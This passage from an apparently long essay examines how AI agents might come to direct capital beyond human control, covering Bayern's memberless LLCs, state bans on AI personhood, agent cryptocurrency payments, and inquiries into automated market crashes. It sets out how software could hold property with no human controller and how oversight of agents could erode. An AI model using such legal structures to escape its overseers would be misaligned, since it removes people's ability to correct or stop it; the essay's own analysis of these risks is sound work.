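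Falling returns are the biggest problem. Agents that profit by outguessing other traders need traders they can outguess, but by the time agents direct half the market, they are mostly trading against one another. Total capital would also be growing by 8% a year at that point, or 17% in the faster case, and the world economy has never sustained growth close to 17%.

Agents' share of capital can also grow without better returns if people keep handing them money. Suppose both groups earn the same return, but each year principals transfer to agents 2% of the capital that people still direct. Agents would then direct half of all capital after about 34 years, much sooner than in the 12% case. Index funds grew in roughly this way. They only try to match the market, and they became enormous because savers kept moving money into them. This growth depends on people continuing to choose it, so it is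 easier to stop than compounding, at least while people still know how to do the work themselves.

### Companies without members

So far, people have kept legal title to the resources that agents direct, but some lawyers think software could get something close to ownership. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern pointed out that Bitcoin lets a program do business for itself without a bank. He suggested giving such a program a limited liability company (LLC) with no owners, who are called members. An LLC can hold property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Its members can arrange its management almost however they like in a private operating agreement.

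*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how a company could be put under the control of software. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program determines, such as one that brokers cloud computing. She then transfers the program and its computers to the company and resigns, leaving a company that has no members and owns the program that runs it.

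In the last step, the company has to continue without members, though companies normally need them. Under the model statute on which more than 20 states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) explains that this is a default, which the operating agreement can change. New York allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement provides.

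Matthew Scherer replies that courts would not let a company continue after its only member left, because legislators clearly never intended that. Bayern doubts that anyone would bring the case. Someone who sold her house to such a company at a fair price has lost nothing, and a court would be unlikely to return the house and let her keep the money. If courts did require members, the founder could create two companies, make each a member of the other, and resign from both. Only one state would need to permit such arrangements, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

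Bayern has the stronger case as long as nothing goes wrong. He concedes that when something does, the state can seek to dissolve the company, and that a program that failed to hire a lawyer would lose lawsuits by default. He also thinks the lack of members hardly matters, because one cooperative person with formal power to change the agreement would serve nearly as well. That person matters a great deal for control, though, because he could replace the program, but he might see no reason to. Bayern mentions that some business owners already receive payments under formulas that software calculates and no human understands in detail.

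In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted Bayern's reading of the law but was horrified by it. LoPucki argued that companies with no human controllers would do best in crime, because they are harder to catch than people and impossible to punish. Most American states will register a company without finding out who controls it. States have little reason to be strict, because they compete for registrations and a company can move to another state to avoid rules. A program that controlled one company could also form others and put more programs in charge of them.

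This explains why governments would struggle to find such companies, but it explains less well why anybody would create them. A human criminal with a good program and an anonymous company has most of the same advantages and keeps the profits. Requiring states to record who controls each company would help against both kinds of company.

Bayern names trust law as another possible route. A trustee holds title to property for someone else's benefit, and the document that creates the trust could require the trustee to follow a program's instructions. The program would then direct the property, while the trustee kept title and the beneficiaries received the income. But the trustee must be a person or a company, owes duties to the beneficiaries, and can be removed if a court finds a breach.

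A program can control money in a cryptocurrency wallet without any legal status, because moving the money requires only a secret key, which a program can store as well as a person can. The program possesses the money but does not legally own it, so it cannot sue if somebody steals the key. Whoever runs the computer can also usually copy the key or switch the machine off.

### Laws against AI personhood

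Several American states have tried to rule out legal rights for AI. Idaho was the first, in 2022, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). Utah's statute, *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms and software from its definition of a person, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

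*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) lists North Dakota as a fourth state that bans AI personhood, but Liebman found that legislators there removed the prohibition before passing the bill and left a general definition of "person". More states may pass bans. In September 2026, Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill that would prevent AI from being considered a person and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

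These laws probably don't stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the company. AI Frontiers notes that the laws leave open whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. Tennessee's bill, as filed in 2025, listed companies as persons immediately before it excluded software. Utah may be different, because its definition of legal personhood covers the rights of "a person other than an individual", and a judge could perhaps treat a company without members as a disguised way of giving those rights to a program. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin go further and would bar AI from owning property or holding corporate office, but an agent doesn't need to do either to direct a landlord's flats while she keeps the title.

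### Agents with wallets

The most famous program with its own money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and strangers later gave it tokens of a joke cryptocurrency it had promoted. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet, so he could have overruled any of the chatbot's decisions about the money.

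Much larger numbers come from x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for data or computing while requesting it. The seller's server replies with a price, and the buyer's program signs a payment, usually in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator then posts the payment to a blockchain (a public ledger) and covers the network fee. Nobody has to approve individual payments.

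The headline totals are nearly useless as a measure of this trade. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted all August payments in x402's technical form and found that 88% of the money passed through one contract that moves funds between blockchains. Of the payments that looked like agents' purchases, 83% came from two loops. In one, a single wallet had paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days.

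In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026 to determine which were real trade. Investigators usually detect wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to look busy, from round amounts and machine-like timing. Legitimate software agents also pay round amounts at regular intervals, so Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money ever left a group of linked wallets.

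Most of the payments do not appear to have been real trade. About 21% of them, with 54% of the value, went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% passed between wallets linked by a common source of funds or suspiciously similar addresses. Some of these may be genuine, since a company that manages wallets for many customers' agents would produce a similar pattern. Real trade therefore totaled between $188,000, the amount shown to have reached a service the researchers could name, and $20.3 million. Because facilitators pay the fees, a seller can fake activity almost for free, and network fees for the entire record came to only about $356,000.

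Even genuine trade may not involve AI, because payments made by an ordinary script leave the same record. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, removed suspicious payments on three blockchains and was left with $25.6 million in payments since May 2025. Hodge attributed 0.6% of that to agents under a strict test and 7.5% under a loose one, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge acknowledges that both tests rely on the assumption that agents pay varying amounts, so they would miss an agent that kept buying the same thing at the same price.

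Other estimates are more favorable. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402 payments up to April 2026 at about $15.0 million after removing wash and test activity, and the crypto research firm Four Pillars (2026) reports that the artificial share has fallen from around 90% to between 20% and 30%. Both rely on data from the analytics firm Artemis. Its filter flags wallets that trade with themselves or pass funds in circles, according to *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by the investment firm a16z crypto. That filter might well miss many of the linked wallets that Ling and colleagues set aside, so the difference in method may explain part of the apparent improvement.

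None of these records shows who held the wallets' keys. Owners can declare in public registries that an agent's wallet is theirs, but Hodge found that most do not. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, note that an agent's registered owner and the wallet that acts for it can have different addresses. Wallet companies often hold the funds of their customers' agents, so an agent that seems to have its own money may be spending from an account that a company can close. None of these researchers identified a wallet that no person could control.

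The sums moved through x402 are also tiny compared with the starting point in the growth example, one per cent of the world's capital, which would be trillions of dollars. Trading programs and purchasing software direct far more money than x402 does, but they spend it through ordinary bank and brokerage accounts held in the names of the people or firms they act for. The evidence so far gives little support to the idea of software accumulating wealth on its own, and it shows almost nothing about how closely people follow what software does with their money.

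### Owners who contribute nothing

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin put to Duvenaud an argument much like Davidson's, that the profits would flow back to the people who own the AI systems. Duvenaud doubted that this would last. He said the owners would neither produce nor decide anything in an economy that might be thousands of times larger than today's, and he was not sure that anyone would keep respecting their property rights. He compared them to kings, who began by owning everything and ended up as figureheads.

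Duvenaud expects the danger to come late. For a long time, people might live in luxury while the machine economy grew around them. Then land or energy would become scarce, and a few people occupying a whole acre would begin to look "criminally decadent". He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small share, which might be very cheap to let them keep.

The British monarchy shows that owners can keep formal title for centuries after giving up both the income and control of their property. The Crown's lands still formally belong to the monarch, but since 1760 successive monarchs have surrendered the revenue in exchange for an allowance, and commissioners now manage the estate. However, the monarchs gave way to a Parliament of people who could raise taxes and armies. Software that only directs capital has no such power over its owners, unless other people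 use it against them or courts and police also come to depend on it.

Owners who take no part in running their property have done well for long periods. A child who inherits a factory cannot run it or judge the people who do, but a court can make the trustee account for every payment and can replace a trustee who cheats. This works because someone competent can read the accounts for the child. If agents ran the factory in a way that no accountant or judge could follow, the child would still own it but would have much less protection. Lawyers can establish that the child's title would hold up in court, and payment records can show how little programs now spend from their own wallets. Neither kind of evidence shows whether a competent outsider, called in after something had gone wrong, could work out what the agents had done.

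## Official inquiries into crashes involving trading software

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5 to 6% in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour, without any news that could justify either movement. The episode became known as the Flash Crash, a term now used for any sharp fall that largely reverses within minutes. The two federal agencies that investigated it could compel firms to hand over records and could question the people who ran the programs, and the exchanges had logged the trading in great detail. With this access, the agencies should have been able to explain what the many trading programs did, if outsiders can do so at all.

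The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, released preliminary findings on 18 May and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In May they had found no sign of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule these out. Their September account of the crash began with a single sale.

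### Minute by minute

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund company was selling to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Prices had been dropping all day, and there were fewer buyers than usual.

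The company left the selling to a program with a very simple rule, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes from the staffs' report. The program was set to target sales equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Anyone who knew this rule could have worked out roughly what the program would do next. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly because people had handled some of the orders.

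High-frequency firms and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts. Such firms rarely want to hold much for long, and by 2:41 the high-frequency firms were selling too. With few other buyers around, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

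The firms' repeated trading of the same contracts raised the volume, and the fund company's program sold faster when volume rose. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 9,000 in the next. If the firms then trade each contract once more, volume doubles and so do the program's sales, even though there are no new buyers.

By 2:45:28, the E-mini market had buy orders left for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, stopped trading for five seconds. The exchange had programmed it to do so whenever a chain of waiting orders was about to push the price too far, so nobody had to decide to stop trading. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed at 2:45:33,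 the price steadied and soon began to climb.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms' programs had paused themselves, and some orders to sell met almost no genuine offers to buy. Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49, and $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. These extreme prices came from placeholder quotes, which market makers posted because they had to quote a price, though they never expected anyone to accept.

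Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, took place at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Trades closer to the 2:40 price stood, so someone who had sold at 50% below it did not get the shares back. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the drop, and most shares were trading at sensible prices again.

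### What would have prevented it

Hardly anyone disputes this sequence, but experts disagree about which parts of it were necessary for the crash. The staffs' account implies that a slower sale, or the same sale on a calmer day, would have done little harm. But the program sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the rest afterwards, largely while prices were rising, so its selling could not have caused a crash without the shortage of buyers.

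Accounts differ even on how the program sold. The market data firm Nanex maintained that the program never placed orders designed to trade immediately and only offered contracts at stated prices for others to take, which would make it a much less aggressive seller. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the fund company's own trading data, found that its orders were split evenly between the two kinds.

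High-frequency firms were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade over four days, including the accounts on both sides. They found that the firms' buying and selling bore the same relation to price movements during the crash as on the three days before it. They explain the crash by how little the intermediaries were willing to hold. Across all four days, the combined holdings of the high-frequency firms and slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

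This does not quite clear the high-frequency firms. In a draft of the same paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these firms had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The published summary omits the second conclusion and reports only that their pattern of trading did not change. Both can be true, because a firm that always sells a little when prices start to slip is harmless on most days but adds to the damage when there are no buyers. An article in the science magazine Nautilus, *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, adds that many firms were using similar algorithms and so moved in the same direction at once. This is correlated behaviour, in which many agents act alike because they share designs, data or instructions.

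Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, put more weight on the connections between markets. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheap in Chicago, traders buy it there and immediately sell an equivalent in New York, such as shares in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This practice, called arbitrage, lets a large seller in Chicago reach buyers in other markets. If it breaks down, the seller can reach only the buyers in the Chicago market. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports that prices for the same shares on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart seconds before they collapsed. This happened in both the index products and the 31 shares that fell hardest.

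On this view, the fund company was as much a victim as a culprit. At the worst point, it was selling E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were offering for the equivalent in SPY. Yueshen estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that this cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right, because something else may have both frightened the arbitrage traders away and caused the crash.

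### The trader in Hounslow

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from west London. Fortune (2015) noted that US regulators had never before alleged that market manipulation played a role in the crash. The CFTC (2015) accused Sarao of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that others see supply or demand that isn't real. His program kept four to six very large sell orders visible, always at least three price steps away from the best offer so that nobody would accept them. On 6 May 2010 it ran for more than two hours and, by the CFTC's estimate, put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price.

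Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016. In a settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), he admitted the allegations in its complaint and also admitted successfully manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), he received a year of home detention instead of prison because he had helped the government so much in finding other cheats.

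The case established that Sarao broke the law, but it is poor evidence about the crash. He could say what he had intended, but he could not know how other firms' programs had responded to his orders. The CFTC counted more than 400 trading days over five years on which he used the same program, and the market collapsed on one of them. His orders were worth only about a twentieth of the fund company's sale. The prosecutors' own timeline puts the end of the program's main run at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

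Aldrich and colleagues tested the accusation against Sarao by examining every change to the visible list of E-mini orders, timed to the millisecond. They found a large number of sell orders far from the current price, as the authorities had alleged, but on the days they studied, orders that far away had almost no effect on what the price did next. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. Their data were consistent with the staffs' explanation that the crash came from a big sale carried out clumsily in a nervous market.

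The researchers did not completely rule out that Sarao's orders mattered. Some firms' programs may have been monitoring orders far from the current price and withdrawn from the market because of them, and nobody can now disprove this. The researchers also raised the possibility that the market was so fragile that any one of millions of actions that day could have set off the fall. In that case, looking for the trader who caused it would be a mistake, and a useful explanation would have to cover how the market became so fragile.

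It is unclear whether the exchange's five-second pause in trading ended the crash. The usual explanation is that the pause gave buyers time to return. But reports of SPY trades had been reaching the market later and later since about the time the crash began, so some traders may have been looking at old prices without realising it. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. The pause and the labels came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects.

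### Good records without the programs

These researchers all had data, but each set was incomplete. Kirilenko and colleagues knew who had made each trade, but they knew its time only to the nearest second and had no records of unfilled orders. Aldrich and colleagues had the orders, with far more precise times, but not the traders' names. Menkveld and Yueshen had the big seller's trades and snapshots of the order book taken 25 milliseconds apart. Combining these sources might settle more, but they would still not include the programs themselves. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts could not see the rules the firms' algorithms followed, and that nobody can rerun the day.

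Researchers who want to know what would have happened without Sarao, or with a slower sale, have to model how everyone else would have reacted. In the model Aldrich and colleagues built, a flash crash becomes more likely as fast traders who take up available offers increase relative to slower investors who care about what companies are worth. They describe the model as consistent with the data but not the only possible explanation, and other researchers could build one that fits equally well.

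After the 2010 Flash Crash, people at individual firms could often explain their own part in it. When agency staff asked why firms had stopped trading, many answered that a price had moved past a preset limit, their program had paused automatically, and employees had then checked whether the data were sound. Defenders of the gradual-loss argument say people could lose this kind of local explanation. Even with such explanations, people could not agree on what caused the crash as a whole.

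### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest dealers in American shares, suffered a disaster that investigators explained almost completely. The firm used a program called an order router to split customers' parent orders into smaller child orders. In the last days of July, a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight.

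The omission was dangerous because the new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg was designed to send child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked. On the eighth server, the switch therefore turned on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it could no longer detect that the parent order was complete.

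When the market opened on 1 August, that server received 212 small customer orders. Over the next 45 minutes the router made more than four million trades in 154 companies' shares, leaving Knight with billions of dollars of unwanted shares. The firm lost more than $460 million. Its staff at first made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them.

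The SEC published its findings in October 2013, more than 14 months after the loss, though Knight had blamed a software installation by the next day. Nobody has offered a serious rival explanation. If the technician had copied the code to the eighth server, or if someone had deleted Power Peg, the loss would not have happened. Engineers can check both claims by running the old program again, without guessing how any other firm would have behaved.

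Investigators reached a clearer answer than in 2010 partly because they asked only why Knight had sent the orders. To explain exactly how far each of the 154 share prices moved, they would have needed to know how other firms' programs reacted to Knight's trades, and they would have faced much the same difficulty as in the Flash Crash. The answer came too late to help Knight, which needed a rescue by outside investors within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

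### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

On 15 October 2014, the market for US government bonds, probably the most important financial market in the world, had an episode similar to the Flash Crash. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds, the annual return a buyer would get, fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rose back to its starting level. Yields rarely move that far in a whole day without major news. Disappointing retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but investigators could not identify a trigger at 9:33.

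Five public bodies, including the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, spent nine months on the case and reported in July 2015. They had detailed records from the main electronic markets, where high-frequency firms did more than half of the trading during those 12 minutes. They could describe how these firms offered smaller amounts at each price as prices moved faster, while banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. But they found no single cause, such as one enormous sale by a fund company or a server that a technician had forgotten.

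They may deserve credit for not naming a culprit. In 2010, one conspicuous seller gave the staffs a natural place to begin their account, which might have been different if that order had been split among 20 unrelated funds. The shortage of standing offers in 2014 explains why such an event was possible, but not why it began at 9:33 on that particular morning.

### The liquidations of October 2025

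Cryptocurrency traders often borrow heavily, and exchanges protect themselves with programs that close a losing trade before the trader's deposit runs out. If a trader puts up $1,000 to take a $10,000 position in bitcoin, a 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange's program sells the position somewhat earlier. The sale pushes the price down a little further, which can trigger the forced sale of another trader's position.

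On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, bitcoin fell by more than a tenth and many smaller coins fell much further. According to the data company CoinGlass, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within a day, affecting about 1.6 million traders. CoinGlass warned that the true figure was probably higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, reported no more than one liquidation per second. Outsiders therefore lacked a complete list of liquidations for the busiest part of the crash.

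The dispute that followed centred on Binance. A token called USDe, which is supposed to be worth about a dollar, dropped to around 65 cents there while holding much closer to a dollar on other markets. Many traders had used it as security for loans, and Binance valued it at the price on its own exchange, so they lost positions that would have survived elsewhere. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation. It denied that USDe's fall had caused the wider crash, saying that prices across the market had hit bottom before USDe fell, and blamed the tariff news and heavy borrowing. In January 2026 Star Xu, the founder of the rival exchange OKX, blamed promotions that had encouraged people to borrow against USDe and buy more of it.

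Binance's argument about timing is strong against the simplest version of that accusation, because a later event cannot have caused an earlier one. Still, both men's companies compete for the same customers, and the exchanges hold the records needed to check these claims. In 2010 an agency with no money at stake could collect every firm's trades and compare them. Cryptocurrency exchanges operate under many governments, and no regulator has comparable authority over all of them.

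### How long an explanation takes

The time it takes to agree on what caused a crash is a useful measure of how well people understand automated markets. It is better measured by when competent outsiders stop offering different explanations than by when official findings are published. Outsiders settled on an explanation for Knight within days. *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016), in the trade publication WatersTechnology, still listed rival theories almost six years after the Flash Crash, and Yueshen wrote after his 2019 paper that the true cause was still not understood. Publication dates would suggest that the Flash Crash was easier to explain, since its findings took less than five months to appear and Knight's took over 14.

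The cases suggest that people can explain a fault inside one firm much more easily than an interaction between many firms. This is probably because Knight's program could be run again, while a whole market cannot be rerun without every participant's programs, including those that did not trade because of the market data they received. Four events are too few to establish this pattern firmly, and a fault inside a firm may become famous because its cause is so clear.

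Automation cannot be the only reason crashes are hard to explain, because economists still argue about the crash of 1929, when people made the decisions and clerks recorded them. Kyle and Obizhaeva, in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, observe that market participants, officials and economists usually cannot explain crashes afterwards, because the amounts sold look too small to have moved prices so far. They think the sales were large relative to how quickly each market normally absorbs trades. Showing that software has reduced people's understanding would require comparing crashes before and after automation and finding the later ones harder to explain. The better records of recent decades may well have made them easier to explain.

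The programs in these cases were also fairly simple. The fund company's rule and the principle by which an exchange closes a losing position each fit in a sentence. The events of 2010, 2012 and 2014 all happened before anyone could have used an LLM to trade. If firms replaced such programs with agents whose reasons nobody can read, an investigator could still ask why a firm had stopped buying at 2:45, but its staff might have no better answer than the agent's own account.

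Markets recovered at least partly from three of these crashes within minutes or hours, although people still disagree about why two of them began. The bond yield ended its volatile morning roughly where it had started. US regulators later added price limits for individual shares and a system for tracking orders across exchanges. They had a rough idea of what had gone wrong and acted without waiting for experts to agree, which suggests that people can correct a market even when nobody can fully explain it.

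Officials open inquiries after dramatic events, so their reports reveal little about how often trading programs misbehave. Smaller crashes are far more common than official reports on them. The reports reveal even less about slow changes. The investigators of the Flash Crash knew which five minutes to study and could compare prices at 2:45 with prices at 2:40. If purchasing agents at thousands of companies gradually began to favour suppliers that served those companies slightly worse, investigators would have no collapse to study and no obvious earlier moment for comparison.

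## Records of trading, advertising and blockchain markets run by machines

On 7 October 2008, shares in Goldman Sachs fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately returned to their previous price. Officials seldom investigate such brief events. But American exchanges publish every trade and every change in their best quotes, so researchers have searched these records for similar events and tried to work out what causes them.

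### Crashes too fast for people

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) looked for sudden moves in share prices from 2006 to 2011. They defined a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times before ticking up and falling by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the same pattern in reverse. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 12 per trading day.

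Their argument depends on how quickly people can react. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in trouble, and most people need about a second to notice a signal and act on it. The sizes of events that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, as slower price movements do, meaning that doubling the size of a move always makes it rarer by the same factor. When the researchers included shorter events, the pattern broke down near the limit of human reaction time. They concluded that on these timescales the market becomes an "all-machine" ecology, in which programs respond only to one another.

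They also built a model to explain why such a market would jump so often. Each of *N* agents has a few of the model's 2^(m+1) strategies for reacting to the last *m* price moves. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they can use only a few past moves. If *m* is 9, there are 1,024 strategies and 100 agents will rarely share one. If *m* is 3, there are only 16, so the agents crowd into the same strategies and buy or sell together. Typical price swings then grow in proportion to *N* instead of roughly its square root, so having four times as many agents makes swings four times as large instead of about twice as large.

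This would be correlated behaviour caused by speed alone, without firms sharing code or data. But the price records did not identify the traders, so Johnson and colleagues could not check whether many programs had sold together. They acknowledged that researchers might need data identifying the traders to choose between their explanation and others.

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) soon offered a rival explanation that does not require a crowd. It examined 5,140 events from four turbulent months, using the same definition, and attributed them to the SEC's trade-through rule, which protects only the best quote on each exchange and not the offers behind it.

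Suppose exchange A has 100 shares for sale at $10.00, 100 at $10.05 and 100 at $10.20. Exchange B has 100 at $10.00 and 1,000 at $10.01. A trader in a hurry can send exchange A an intermarket sweep order, which instructs it to fill the order immediately without checking prices elsewhere. The trader must also send orders to buy the best-priced shares on other exchanges, here B's 100 shares at $10.00. The rest of the order can then be filled on A at prices up to $10.20, while 1,000 shares at $10.01 go unsold on B.

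Golub and colleagues attributed 68% of the events to sweep orders and another 5% to exchanges' automatic routing, which can have the same effect. They could not classify the remaining 28%. Sweep orders accounted for 87% of the trades in these events. By comparison, they made up 32% of trading volume on the day of the 2010 Flash Crash, according to research Golub and colleagues cite.

This is better evidence than the fit of a model, because the exchanges marked the sweep orders at the time. It explains how an order moved the price so far, but not why someone was willing to trade at such bad prices. Golub and colleagues suspected high-frequency firms because ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders themselves, although a broker might send one for a slow client. The SEC may soon abolish the trade-through rule. A sharp change in the number of these events afterwards would support the view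 that regulation had shaped them.

In June 2013, Gregg Berman, an SEC official with access to every order on the national exchanges, gave a third explanation for sudden moves in single shares. He said most came from human mistakes, such as typing an extra zero or placing a large order to be filled all at once (Carrier Management, 2013). In the cases it examined, the SEC had found none in which high-frequency trading caused or amplified the move.

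Berman had the best data in this dispute, but he may have been talking about different events from the academics. The recent examples in the news were falls of 10%, 50% or even 99%, far above the academics' 0.8% threshold. In FA Magazine's *Sudden Stock Crashes Mostly Show Human Error, SEC's Berman Says*, Sal Arnuk, a broker and critic of modern markets, said that even if a person makes the initial mistake, the structure of the market amplifies it.

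More recent data point to gaps in the order book. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) applied the same rule to 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on one day, 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines, which weakens the increase as evidence of a market getting out of hand. At the time, many small investors were buying shares that professionals had bet against, which forced the professionals to buy too.

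The events clustered just after the main trading session opened and just after it closed, when offers are sparse. The largest jumps also tended to involve little trading. Henrichs and colleagues think cancelled offers leave a gap, and an ordinary order that reaches the gap then causes the jump. If so, it hardly matters whether a person or a program sent the order, since either can cancel an offer. The researchers did not have the full order book, so they could not see the gaps form.

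All these explanations could be partly right. A clerk might type an extra zero, a sweep order might carry the mistake to a single exchange, and cancelled offers might already have left few buyers there. But preventing the next event requires knowing which part matters most, because checking clerks' orders would do little about crowded strategies. Researchers still disagree about the causes more than a decade after Johnson and colleagues published their count.

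### Whether fast traders calm prices

It should be easier to tell whether high-frequency firms make sudden price moves worse when the data show which trades were theirs. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) uses such data from the Nasdaq exchange, which had identified 26 high-frequency firms and marked every trade involving one of them.

An earlier version of the study is a chapter of co-author Sokolov's thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017). The researchers divided trading in 40 large companies' shares during 2008 and 2009 into ten-second intervals and selected the 0.1% with the most extreme price changes, after allowing for movements in the whole market. In these 45,200 intervals, the price moved by almost 0.5% on average, about 17 times as much as usual.

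On average, the fast firms traded against the move, buying while others sold, even during the largest moves and when the price did not recover afterwards. But when several companies' shares moved sharply at once, the firms took more of the available offers than they supplied. Sokolov suggests that they had built up so much risk across different shares that their own safety limits made them stop. A regulator who looked only at single shares would therefore conclude that these firms steady the market, and would miss the reversal on the most important days, when several shares move sharply together.

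Other studies have reached less favourable conclusions about high-frequency traders. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) found that fast firms used up liquidity during flash crashes even when the exchange was rewarding them for providing it, and that slower traders bought at the reduced prices. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that the firms start such events, but found that they make them worse.

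Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define an event. Suppose a share's price falls 1% in half a second while fast firms sell 5,000 shares, and the same firms buy 8,000 over the rest of a ten-second interval. Over the whole interval they are net buyers of 3,000 shares, although they were selling while the price fell. Desagre and colleagues avoid fixed intervals and locate the start and end of each event from the sequence of price changes. They call the choice of method critical and warn regulators against hasty conclusions. Sokolov reports similar results with one-second intervals, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out, because many of the events last less than half a second.

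Even with the traders identified, experts disagree about whether high-frequency firms were helping, but they agree that these firms do not usually start such events.

### Races measured in millionths of a second

Researchers have explained high-frequency firms' everyday profits better than their part in crashes. Suppose a market maker is offering a share at £10.00 when public news makes it worth £10.02. The market maker rushes to cancel the offer, and other firms rush to buy first. They have all seen the same news, so the firm whose message arrives first wins. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

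For years nobody could tell how common latency arbitrage was, because an order book records only the attempts that succeed. If five firms try to buy a share and one gets it, the book shows one trade and not the four failed attempts. The writer Michael Lewis claimed that the market was rigged, while a lobbyist for high-frequency firms called widespread latency arbitrage a myth.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, identified firms that had tried to trade but were too late. Britain's financial regulator, where two of the researchers worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message that traders had exchanged with the London Stock Exchange concerning 350 companies over 43 days in 2015. The 2.2 billion messages included the exchange's replies to these failed attempts.

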